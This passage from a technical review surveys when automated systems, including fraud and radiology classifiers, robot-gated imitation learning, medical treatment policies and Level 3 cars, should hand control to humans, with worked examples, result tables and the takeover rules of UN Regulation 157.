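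A test of the system used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two categories and guessed on the rest, but the categories each expert knew gradually changed. The system mostly chose experts who were right, and its overall accuracy rose as their knowledge changed.

Random checks, however, become a slow way to notice that an expert has recovered. In this experiment, the share of random choices falls to 3.2% by the last article. Each random choice is among seven options (four categories and three experts), so by then each expert gets a random check about once in 220 articles. More than half of the random choices assign a category at random instead of consulting an expert, which is harmless for archived news but would be hard to justify for a patient's scan.

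The DeCCaF paper proposes a safer form of checking for a different purpose. Each analyst would occasionally receive randomly selected alerts, which would provide a fair sample of their work and new data for retraining. A hospital could do the same with scans that a second radiologist will read anyway. But confirming a diagnosis can take weeks, and delay can make feedback less useful. In the CIFAR-10H test, delivering the outcomes only every ten steps cut the benefit of feedback for annotator 454 from 0.36 points to 0.15.

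### Oversight and surveillance

When a policy moves cases away from a tired person, people check less of the model's work. The policy's estimates of how well the model and the human perform can both be wrong. If a new scanner makes the model unreliable during a night shift, a fatigue-aware policy may still assign it most cases because the radiologist's record looks worst then. Mou and colleagues therefore want experts to be able to override the system, which works only if someone still sees the cases the model keeps.

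The same methods log when each worker was right or wrong, hour by hour. Managers could use that log as easily as the rejector does, and Mou and colleagues recommend using it only for deferral decisions. Alves and colleagues point out that if the system gives the hardest alerts to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate goes up while colleagues with easier work appear to improve. Employers who judge performance on those figures could penalise their best analysts. The random samples of alerts would help here too, because every analyst's sample would be equally difficult on average.

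### Takeover time and knowledge of the situation

All of these methods depend on cases being able to wait, as fraud alerts and X-rays can. In FALCON and the work of Mou and colleagues, the human answers each deferred case before the next one arrives, no matter how long they would need to switch their attention to it. Saketos and colleagues penalize waiting, but at a constant rate, and a late answer is still correct and useful. A model of a handover of control would need a penalty that jumps when the time budget runs out.

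The methods also assume that each case comes with everything the human needs to know. An analyst can read an application from the beginning, but the pilots of flight 447 had to work out what their aircraft was already doing. Before the autopilot disconnected, the number of handovers that night would have been zero, which corresponds to 90% accuracy on FALCON's example curve, near the top of the range. That count would not have reflected the pilots' lack of training at high altitude, and it can't represent skill that fades because people so rarely have to take over from the automation.

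Mou and colleagues note that their rejector could use measurements of the expert's physical state instead of the time, and FALCON's developers plan to add fatigue signals. Neither group has tested this, and such measurements would reflect the expert's alertness but not their knowledge of the situation.

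## Robot control and medical treatment: when to switch and how often

Reading an X-ray takes one decision, but a robot arm that threads a ring over a peg needs about a hundred movements. A rejector could give any of them to a human, so the choice between model and human comes up at every time step. Each choice also affects the later ones. If the arm grips the ring badly and a human takes over twenty steps later, the human starts with that grip. Medical treatment works the same way over days or years, because a drug given now can affect which drugs will work later.

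In robot control and medical treatment, a rule that compares the model with the human one step at a time may pass control back and forth so often that the human gets little done, or it may switch only once the harm is visible and hard to undo. Research on robots that call a human supervisor has concentrated on the first problem, and a method designed for medical treatment addresses the second.

### How one threshold causes chatter

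Many of these robots learn by interactive imitation learning, in which they copy a human who helps during practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three forms of help. In the original method, DAgger, the human supplies the right action for the states the robot reaches. In human-gated methods, the human watches the robot and takes control when it struggles. In robot-gated methods, the system decides when to call the human, who can do other work in the meantime.

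SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho published in a 2017 paper on autonomous driving, is robot-gated, meaning that the system determines when the human takes over. One network controls the robot, and a second predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the human's by more than a set amount. If so, the human controls that step, and otherwise the robot does. The same test applies whoever is in control, so when the second network's score hovers around the threshold, control switches rapidly back and forth, which is called chatter.

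*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) kept this test for calling the human but changed the test for returning control to the robot. While the human is in control, the system can measure the difference between the human's action and the one the robot would have taken, so it no longer needs to predict it. It returns control only when this difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is the hysteresis band.

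Take ten steps with invented scores, and assume for simplicity that predicted and measured differences are equal:

| Step | Score | One threshold at 0.50 | Call at 0.50, return below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | robot | robot |
| 2 | 0.52 | human | human |
| 3 | 0.47 | robot | human |
| 4 | 0.55 | human | human |
| 5 | 0.48 | robot | human |
| 6 | 0.53 | human | human |
| 7 | 0.41 | robot | human |
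| 8 | 0.35 | robot | human |
| 9 | 0.22 | robot | robot |
| 10 | 0.18 | robot | robot |
| Switches | | 6 | 2 |
| Steps under human control | | 3 | 7 |

The example also holds the scores fixed, although in a real task the human's actions would change them.

Hysteresis saves four switches here but adds four steps of human work. To weigh one against the other, Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

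B = L · C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the human takes, and L is the switching latency, measured in the time one action takes. The latency covers stopping other work, taking the controls and working out what the robot is doing. The burden in the example is 6L + 3 with one threshold and 2L + 7 with two. They are equal at L = 1, so hysteresis is better whenever a switch takes longer than a single action.

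### LazyDAgger's tests

The first tests used three simulated walking machines, with a program as the supervisor. LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on the three machines, and its robots performed at least as well. On the first machine, LazyDAgger's burden was lower at any latency. On the other two, it needed more supervisor actions, so its burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions respectively.

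These reductions do not measure the effect of the hysteresis band alone. Hoque and colleagues also tuned the threshold for calling the supervisor, usually setting it higher than SafeDAgger's, and added random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot would encounter more varied situations. Either change could affect the number of switches.

A test on a real robot separates the causes better. A two-armed robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle, with a person helping through a point-and-click screen. The robot did not learn during this test, and nobody added noise. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger used the same rule for calling the person. The table gives totals over ten attempts.

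| Method | Successful folds | Switches | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 | none | none | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

Under SafeDAgger, the person made an average of about 1.3 moves before control returned to the robot, which was too few to get the cloth past the difficult stages. Under LazyDAgger, the average was about four. LazyDAgger's two thresholds were equal in this test, leaving no band between them, so the improvement came from comparing the robot's proposed action with what the person had actually done. SafeDAgger relied on a prediction instead, and often returned control too early.

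Better rules for returning control to the robot cannot help if the system never hands control to the person. In both of LazyDAgger's failed attempts, the network did not predict that the robot was about to act very differently from how the person would have acted.

### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

A large difference between the robot's action and the human's is not always dangerous. An arm can take many paths through empty space, but a small error while it grasps something can ruin the attempt. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaced the predicted difference with two other scores.

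The first is novelty, which they measure by how much five copies of the robot's control network disagree about the next action. This is the same idea as the ensemble in Daedalean's runway monitor. The second is risk. A further network estimates the probability Q that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with success further in the future counting slightly less, and the risk is 1 − Q. ThriftyDAgger applies these rules:

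call the human if novelty > δ_h or risk > β_h

return control if the difference in actions < δ_r and risk < β_r

The return threshold for risk, β_r, is lower than β_h, which creates a hysteresis band. The supervisor chooses a budget, the share of time steps at which the system may call, instead of setting the four thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1%, δ_h and β_h are set so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed each one. The budget is approximate because the 1% applies to novelty and risk separately. In the main simulation, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so together they used nearly twice the budget.

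Hoque and colleagues also rewrote the burden formula as

B = C · (L + I)

Here C counts only handovers to the human, L covers the switch in both directions, and I is the average number of actions the human takes per handover. If L is large, the number of handovers matters much more than their length, which is the reason to budget calls.

They tested the system on the task of threading a ring over a peg, in simulation. After training, each robot made 100 attempts alone and 20 with a human available:

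| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Calls per successful attempt with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 17 of 20 | 4.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 11 of 20 | 1.7 |
| Human decides when to intervene | 57% | 20 of 20 | 1.2 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 20 of 20 | 1.4 |

LazyDAgger called the human less than half as often as SafeDAgger but succeeded less often with help, even though its robot was better on its own. With 20 attempts each, some of that gap may be chance. Still, few switches are good only if the remaining calls come at the right moments. The novelty and risk scores both seem to matter for this timing. ThriftyDAgger succeeded with help in 12 of 20 attempts without the novelty score, and in 18 of 20 without the risk score.

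In a user study, ten people then each supervised three simulated robots at once. When no robot needed help, they played a game of finding matching pairs of cards. A chime signalled when to switch screens and take over a robot, and if several robots needed help, the others waited in a queue. In a fourth condition, participants had no card game, watched all three robots continuously and decided for themselves when to intervene. The table gives averages per session.

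| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found | Tasks completed | Robot waiting time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 | 25.8 |
| Human decides | 10.6 | 198 | no game | 5.1 | not measured |

If each takeover takes as long as ten actions, the burden is 455 for SafeDAgger, 320 for LazyDAgger and 258 for ThriftyDAgger. Switching then accounts for almost half of SafeDAgger's burden. Participants also found SafeDAgger more frustrating than the other two robot-gated methods, and felt that its robots kept calling them back to very similar situations.

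The study is useful evidence because real people had to switch from one task to another, but a robot in the queue stood still. LazyDAgger's design also assumes that the task can pause until the human is ready. Neither formula has a term for what happens to the robot during the switch, and both treat L as the same whether the person is idle or absorbed in the card game. Hoque and colleagues do suggest that the budget could vary with the supervisor's availability and be lower at night, for example.

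### Learning when a call is worth making

ThriftyDAgger can keep calling for help in unfamiliar states that the robot already handles well. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, a system that aims to learn directly when a human would step in. AIM begins with one or two practice runs in which the expert watches and intervenes. It then trains a network to score the expert's actions −1 and any robot action that differs from them by more than a tolerance +1. Another training term passes high scores back to the earlier states that lead to them, so the system can call for help before the mistake happens.

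AIM calls the expert when the score is among the highest 5% for states the robot has visited. It returns control to the robot when the robot's action is within the tolerance of the expert's. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's and the scores fall.

In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, AIM's car reached its destination in 82% of test runs after 2,000 steps of expert control, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the term that passes scores backwards, AIM's success rate fell to 57%, which suggests that much of its advantage came from looking ahead. During training, the expert did 24% of the driving with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger. The expert was a neural network that took over instantly and never tired, and Cai and colleagues did no tests with people.

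A simpler way to prevent chatter is never to give control back to the robot. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), the human who takes over keeps control until the end of the attempt, so there is at most one handover. The system uses a general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calls the human if this estimate has fallen steadily over the last 75 steps, as when the robot drops an object, or has shown no upward trend over the last 225 steps, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

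The same settings worked on eight tasks. On the four that used a real robot arm, the robot's average success rate when working alone rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds of human correction, compared with 53% under ThriftyDAgger. Li and colleagues describe the method as reactive because it calls a human only after evidence of failure has appeared, and the robot may repeat failed grasps for several seconds first. They consider it poorly suited to high-risk settings or to failures that are hard to recover from.

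All these rules assume that the human's help will be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, instead trained an alert policy to account for how much an intervention is likely to help. Their robot explores unknown ground, and a person can help by placing waypoints on a map. During training, the network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after human help. Reinforcement learning rewarded alerts that led to newly explored ground and penalised those that did not. The policy's inputs include the time since the last alert.

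They first checked in simulation that help made a difference. From 40 starting points, they ran the robot once with an intervention and once without, and it explored 7.7 square metres more with help. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking photographs of objects it had found. One session had no alerts, and another used a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

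| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The difference in recovery time could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. These results come closer than the earlier ones to measuring what a human adds at a particular moment. However, the policy used the robot's situation and the results of past interventions to estimate the value of help. It had no information about whether the person was looking at the map or at a photograph, although participants said that alerts helped most when they were focused on the photographs.

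### Deferring now or one step later

In medicine, the greater danger is often handing over too late. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, note that earlier deferral methods consider only the immediate result of each decision. Their method compares letting the human choose the treatment now with letting the model choose now, when the human can still take over from the next step. Both options assume the same deferral rule afterwards, so the only difference is the effect of waiting one step.

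Write V_human for the expected total of all future rewards if the human decides now, V_model for the total if the model decides now, and c for the charge for using the human. The rule is

defer if P(V_model < V_human − c) > τ

The method uses a probability because nobody knows exactly how a patient will respond. It draws many plausible versions of the patient's response from past records and calculates the share in which deferring now gives the better total. If that share is above the safety threshold τ, the human decides. A program computes the totals by starting at the last time step and working backwards.

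One of the tests shows why this can favour an early handover. An artificial patient moves between eight states. One state costs 5 points and each of the others earns 1. In three of the harmless states, the model tends to choose the action that makes the bad state more likely. Suppose that its action leads there with a probability of 50%, the human's action with a probability of 10%, and c is 0.5:

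| Who decides now | Reward now | Expected reward at next step | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Human | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A rule based only on the present reward keeps the model, because the reward is 1 point either way and keeping the model avoids the charge. It defers once the patient is in the bad state, when the 5 points are already lost. The sequential rule defers one step earlier, but it would keep the model at that step if the two actions were equally likely to lead to the bad state, because waiting would then lose no points.

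Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the artificial patient, on a diabetes simulator and on the records of 32,960 people treated for HIV. In the diabetes test, each simulated patient gradually changed into a different one over 24 hours, so a treatment policy learned on the first patient became less suitable. The two HIV studies examined when to move patients to a different drug policy as the virus became resistant. The table gives the average total reward, with the share of steps deferred in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a column and exclude the charge c.

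| Method | Artificial patient | Diabetes | HIV, study 1 | HIV, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert policy alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Sequential rule | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| Same method, immediate reward only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Loss of Mozannar and Sontag | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |

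The sequential rule had the highest reward in every column, though in the first HIV study its lead over the expert policy was within the margin of error. Early handover helps most when harm takes time to appear, and looking ahead made almost no difference in the diabetes test, where the effects of a dose show up quickly. *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), the first version of the work, found much the same in a sepsis simulator, where the reward was −0.34 with the sequential rule, −0.39 with a rule that considered only immediate rewards and −0.83 with the model alone.

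The benefit also depends on a good model of how patients change. When the method assumed a constant response to treatment, it deferred at every step in the artificial and diabetes tests. In the first HIV study, ignoring the uncertainty about patients' responses cut the reward from 14.8 to 9.3.

No clinician took part in these tests. The "expert" was a treatment policy learned by a program or supplied by guidelines or clinical collaborators, and it took effect as soon as the rule deferred. A doctor called to an unfamiliar patient would need time to read the notes. An early handover may provide that time, but the rule does not account for it. If the doctor needed three steps to prepare, the rule should compare her starting work in three steps with her starting in four.

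### The price of fewer switches

A designer can widen a hysteresis band by raising the threshold for calling the human or by lowering the threshold for returning control. Raising the call threshold delays the handover. If the score climbs by 0.04 per step, moving that threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 delays the call by five steps. Lowering the return threshold does not delay the first call, but it keeps the human at work for longer. It is the safer choice when a late handover is dangerous.

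Long periods of human control also have drawbacks, especially when one person supervises several robots. In the user study, LazyDAgger led to fewer than half as many takeovers as SafeDAgger, but each one lasted about twice as long. The person took only 6% fewer actions in total, and the robots waited almost as long as they did with SafeDAgger. But a person who stays in control for longer has more time to understand the situation and may give better help.

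A minimum dwell time can also prevent chatter by keeping control with the human for a fixed number of steps after each handover. In the ten-step example, one threshold at 0.50 with a minimum of four steps gives two switches and five steps of human control, a better result than hysteresis gave. With a minimum of three steps, the robot gets control back at step 5 and loses it at step 6, making four switches and six human steps. The result depends on how long the disturbance lasts, which the designer has to guess. A minimum period for the robot would be more dangerous, because it could block an urgent handover to the human.

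A third option is to charge for each switch. Suppose the human would do better than the robot by an amount g on every step, that this would continue for n steps, and that a switch costs k. Ignoring the cost of any later switch, the system should

call the human if n · g > k

return control if n · g < −k

For values of g between −k/n and k/n, whoever has control should keep it. A switching charge therefore produces a hysteresis band, which widens as the charge increases. Without a switching charge, a single threshold would be best. Joshi and colleagues apply their charge c to every step the human handles rather than to each change of control. This moves the threshold but creates no band, so their rule could still alternate between model and doctor. Alternating would matter little in the HIV studies, where steps were four to six months apart, but it could matter more in the diabetes simulation,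 where decisions were made every 15 minutes.

None of the experiments described here used a real car or aircraft. The closest was AIM's driving simulator, where the expert was a neural network. But aviation has rules that resemble these methods. EASA instructs pilots to wait for 30 seconds of consistent speeds before re-engaging the autopilot, so a single good reading is not enough to return control. The stall warning on flight 447 had no such protection and switched off and on at the same measured speed.

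## Automated cars: takeover time, time budget and readiness

A robot that needs help can often stand still until someone comes, but a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second. Handing over in time is hardest in conditional automation, which is Level 3 on SAE International's scale of driving automation. A Level 3 car does all the driving under set conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather, and its driver may look away. When the car reaches the limits of those conditions, known as its operational design domain, it issues a takeover request, and the driver must be back in control before time runs out. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road throughout, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver as a fallback.

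### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on this handover. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The average was 2.72 seconds in a meta-analysis they cite of 520 takeover cases, but means in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

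Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a minority take far longer, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for them. Takeover times on real roads can also differ from those in simulators. Reports from four car manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, give an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road.

The review lists 23 influences on takeover time, including drowsiness, workload, traffic and the form of the alert. The table gives some of the review's examples, from experiments by Körber and others (2016), Li and others (2018) and Yoon and others (2019).

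| Experiment | Driver's other activity | Conditions | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Körber, young drivers | none | light traffic | 2.58 s |
| Körber, young drivers | none | dense traffic | 3.52 s |
| Körber, young drivers | phone conversation | light traffic | 2.76 s |
| Körber, older drivers | none | light traffic | 2.41 s |
| Li, young drivers | reading | light traffic, low urgency | 3.61 s |
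| Li, older drivers | reading | light traffic, low urgency | 4.33 s |
| Yoon, all ages | watching video | visual alert | 2.42 s |
| Yoon, all ages | watching video | visual alert with sound | 1.97 s |

In Körber's experiment, dense traffic delayed takeovers much more than a phone conversation did. Age affected takeover times in Li's experiment but not in Körber's. The standard deviations in these rows run from about 0.9 to 1.8 seconds, so times often varied more between drivers in the same condition than the averages varied between conditions.

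Takeover time also depends on the time budget, because people hurry when they have to. In one experiment from the review, drivers took 2.05 seconds on average with a budget of 5 seconds and 2.60 seconds with a budget of 10. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, cite a study of non-critical takeovers in which times ranged from about 2 to over 40 seconds. A takeover time measured under one budget therefore may not hold under another.

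### Hands on the wheel, stable control and an understood situation

Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel. Studies in the review found that this time hardly varies across situations, probably because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues instead measured up to the driver's first conscious input because it reflects what the driver has decided to do.

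Even after that input, the driver may not have full control of the car. A driver who brakes after two seconds may still be swerving after four. Very short time budgets tend to produce quick but poor takeovers because drivers overreact, so a fast response can be a bad sign, as it was on flight 447.

Drivers may take even longer to understand the situation. Gold and others found in 2013 that drivers had low awareness of their surroundings with a budget of 7 seconds, the one researchers use most often. In a small experiment in the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), twelve people took over a simulated car. In some runs, a flashing red box appeared round a side mirror when another vehicle was about to enter the blind spot. Drivers were less likely to hit that vehicle when the box appeared, which suggests that some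 drivers who had taken back control still didn't know what was beside them.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the international rules for automated lane keeping on motorways. The rules have been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original text capped speed at 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Two further proposals in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* concern how approval authorities share information and would not change takeover timing.

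The Regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. The car keeps driving after issuing it, and events then follow a set order:

| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops films and other entertainment on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one that the driver can feel |
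| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |

In a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops where the risk is lowest. This may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself, and is otherwise the lane it is already in. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

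The Regulation requires the car to escalate its warning within four seconds and to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over. Mostafavi and colleagues mistakenly give four seconds as the Regulation's minimum transition time and use it as a fallback in their proposed system.

A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit. For an event known in advance, such as reaching its exit, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before it gets there. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres ahead.

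Sudden events don't allow this. At 130 km/h, the sensors must be able to see at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds, so the car can't rely on the driver to avoid a stationary lorry that appears at the edge of that range. The Regulation makes the car responsible for emergency braking, and 150 metres is enough to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. The car must wait ten seconds for its driver to take over, but the road ahead may not stay clear for that long.

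The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. Otherwise, it must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the demand and another ten before the car began to stop, though a manufacturer may choose to have the car react sooner.

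Someone engrossed in a film can pass this check. The Regulation has a stricter test for the handover itself. If a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to the demand, the car gives them control only if it also detects that they are looking at the road or mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. A driver can pass this test by glancing ahead, without having noticed a motorcycle alongside.

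### Which Level 3 cars are on sale

In Europe, the two manufacturers that brought Level 3 to market have been withdrawing it. Mercedes-Benz won the first approval in Germany in late 2021 for Drive Pilot, which worked only in congested motorway traffic, by day and in good weather. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that Mercedes has left the system out of the S-Class launched in January 2026 and the updated EQS. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW does not offer its system on the updated 7 Series because of weak demand but is still developing it.

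Other companies are still working towards Level 3. Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026).

The reasons given for the withdrawals are commercial, so the withdrawals are little evidence of whether drivers take over safely. But with few such cars on the road, most evidence on takeovers will keep coming from simulators.

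### Predicting readiness

Under Regulation 157, a driver is either available or not. Researchers have also tried to predict how quickly and how well a particular driver would take over at a given moment.

Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, describe DeepTake, a system that uses a neural network to predict whether the driver will respond to a takeover request, whether the takeover time will be short, medium or long, and how good the takeover will be. The network takes measurements from the driver's body, answers to a survey taken before the drive, the type of activity the driver is engaged in and data from the vehicle.

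Drivers had to steer round an obstacle in their own lane on a simulated highway. In a high-quality takeover, the car moved sideways by 3.5 to 7 metres, or about one lane. At 7 to 10 metres, the driver cleared the obstacle but swerved too far, and below 3.5 metres the car stayed in its lane. Mostafavi and colleagues report that DeepTake was 96% accurate in predicting whether the driver would respond, 93% for takeover time and 83% for takeover quality. Earlier models that predicted time or quality had reached 61% to 79%.

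DeepTake's takeover time ends when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel, so the 93% applies to predicting when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, not when the driver has regained conscious control. A high score for predicting whether drivers respond may also mean little if nearly all of them do. A deferral rule would most need the prediction of takeover quality, which is the least accurate of the three. Mostafavi and colleagues cite work showing that such models perform much worse with new drivers and unfamiliar scenarios.

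The AAA Foundation study examined which signals help predict how well a driver takes over. Thirty-two people, with an average age of 26, played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car until they had to take over. The researchers recorded glances, pupils, heart rate and galvanic skin response, which is the change in the skin's electrical conductance with sweating. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted takeover performance best, using data from the last 11 seconds before the takeover. Skin response was the most informative signal, followed by heart rate.

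Signals of a driver's readiness are hard to collect in an ordinary car. Liang and colleagues note that noise and the wearer's movements interfere with wearable heart-rate sensors. They rate steering-wheel and pedal sensors, which show whether hands and feet are in position, as widely validated. Where a driver is looking strongly predicts a delayed response, and cameras can track gaze and head position, but they can fail in poor light or when their view is obstructed.

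Even a fairly accurate monitor would give many false warnings, because most drivers are ready most of the time. Suppose 50 drivers in 1,000 are unready, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the unready drivers and 90% of the ready ones. It flags 45 unready drivers and 95 ready ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. The other five unready drivers get no warning.

Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that when the car predicts a driver would take over too slowly or too poorly, it could warn the driver to pay less attention to other activities. This early warning could make the driver readier before any handover.

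### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

Experiments usually give every driver the same time budget. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. If the budget is long, drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Beyond some point, extra seconds no longer make the takeover safer.

An adaptive budget would instead depend on the driver and the situation:

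time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to steer or brake around the problem after the driver's first conscious input. Liang and colleagues subtracted measured takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten studies and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) studied what buffer drivers need by having 57 people each complete nine takeovers in a simulator. While the car drove itself at 100 km/h, the participant watched a blue box and pressed a button when its position repeated. This task had three levels of difficulty, and traffic was absent, moderate or dense. Seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, three beeps sounded and a message told the driver to take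 over, pass the crash and return to the right-hand lane. Participants then rated their satisfaction and sense of risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

Nobody crashed with seven seconds to take over, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. The harder memory tasks made drivers feel more at risk but did not significantly affect braking or steering. Results were best on most measures with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, and Liang and colleagues conclude that this range may be the best compromise between safety and comfort.

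The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers didn't assign the buffers. With the budget fixed at 7 seconds, a driver had a buffer of 5 or 6 seconds only by responding within 1 or 2 seconds. Those quick responses may have come from better drivers or easier situations, either of which would improve the results regardless of the buffer's effect. The apparent levelling-off at 5 to 6 seconds is also at the end of the range that a 7-second budget allows. Li, Wang and others did assign buffers of 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds in a 2021 experiment, and participants liked 4 seconds best.

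The participants' stated preferences are the better support for a longer budget. Most wanted more than seven seconds. Those who had taken over within about three seconds would have liked a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower ones 5.30. Liang and colleagues turned this into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. They also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets, 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14. The two give:

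| Predicted takeover time | Budget under the rule | Budget on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 8.72 s |
| 3.5 s | 8.80 s | 9.15 s |
| 5.0 s | 10.30 s | 10.44 s |

Because of a step in the rule, a driver who needs 3.5 seconds gets a shorter budget than one who needs 3.0, and a small prediction error could shorten a slow driver's budget by half a second or more. The straight line avoids this.

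The rule came closer than a fixed seven seconds to the time budgets participants had asked for. Its average error was 13% lower, and its root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 16% lower. But most people wanted longer than seven seconds, so that baseline was easy to beat, and a fixed nine seconds might have done nearly as well. No participant drove with an adaptive budget. Liang and colleagues restrict adaptive budgets to situations that are not time-critical, since a driver can't be given ten seconds' notice of a car that has just cut in.

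### The deferral rule with a time limit

The standard rule for learning to defer hands a case to the human if q ≥ p. In a car, let p be the chance that the car handles the situation safely and q the chance that the driver does so once in control. The driver must also get there in time. Write T for the takeover time and B for the time budget. If a late takeover always fails, the rule becomes

defer if P(T ≤ B) · q ≥ p

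The numbers in this example are invented. The car has an 85% chance of handling confusing roadworks, and a driver in control has a 95% chance. Takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long right tail seen in experiments. The median is 2 seconds for a driver watching the road and 3.5 seconds for one watching a film, and the standard deviation of the log takeover time is 0.5 for both.

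| Time budget | Road-watcher in time | Road-watcher in time and successful | Film-watcher in time | Film-watcher in time and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 79% | 75% | 38% | 36% |
| 6 s | 99% | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 10 s | over 99% | 95% | 98% | 93% |

The standard rule would hand over in all six cases, because 95% is more than 85%. If the rule also accounts for the time limit, the car should keep control with either driver when the budget is 3 seconds and hand over to either when it is 10. At 6 seconds, it should hand over only to the driver who is watching the road. Handing over becomes the better choice at 3.7 seconds for that driver and at 6.5 seconds for the one watching the film.

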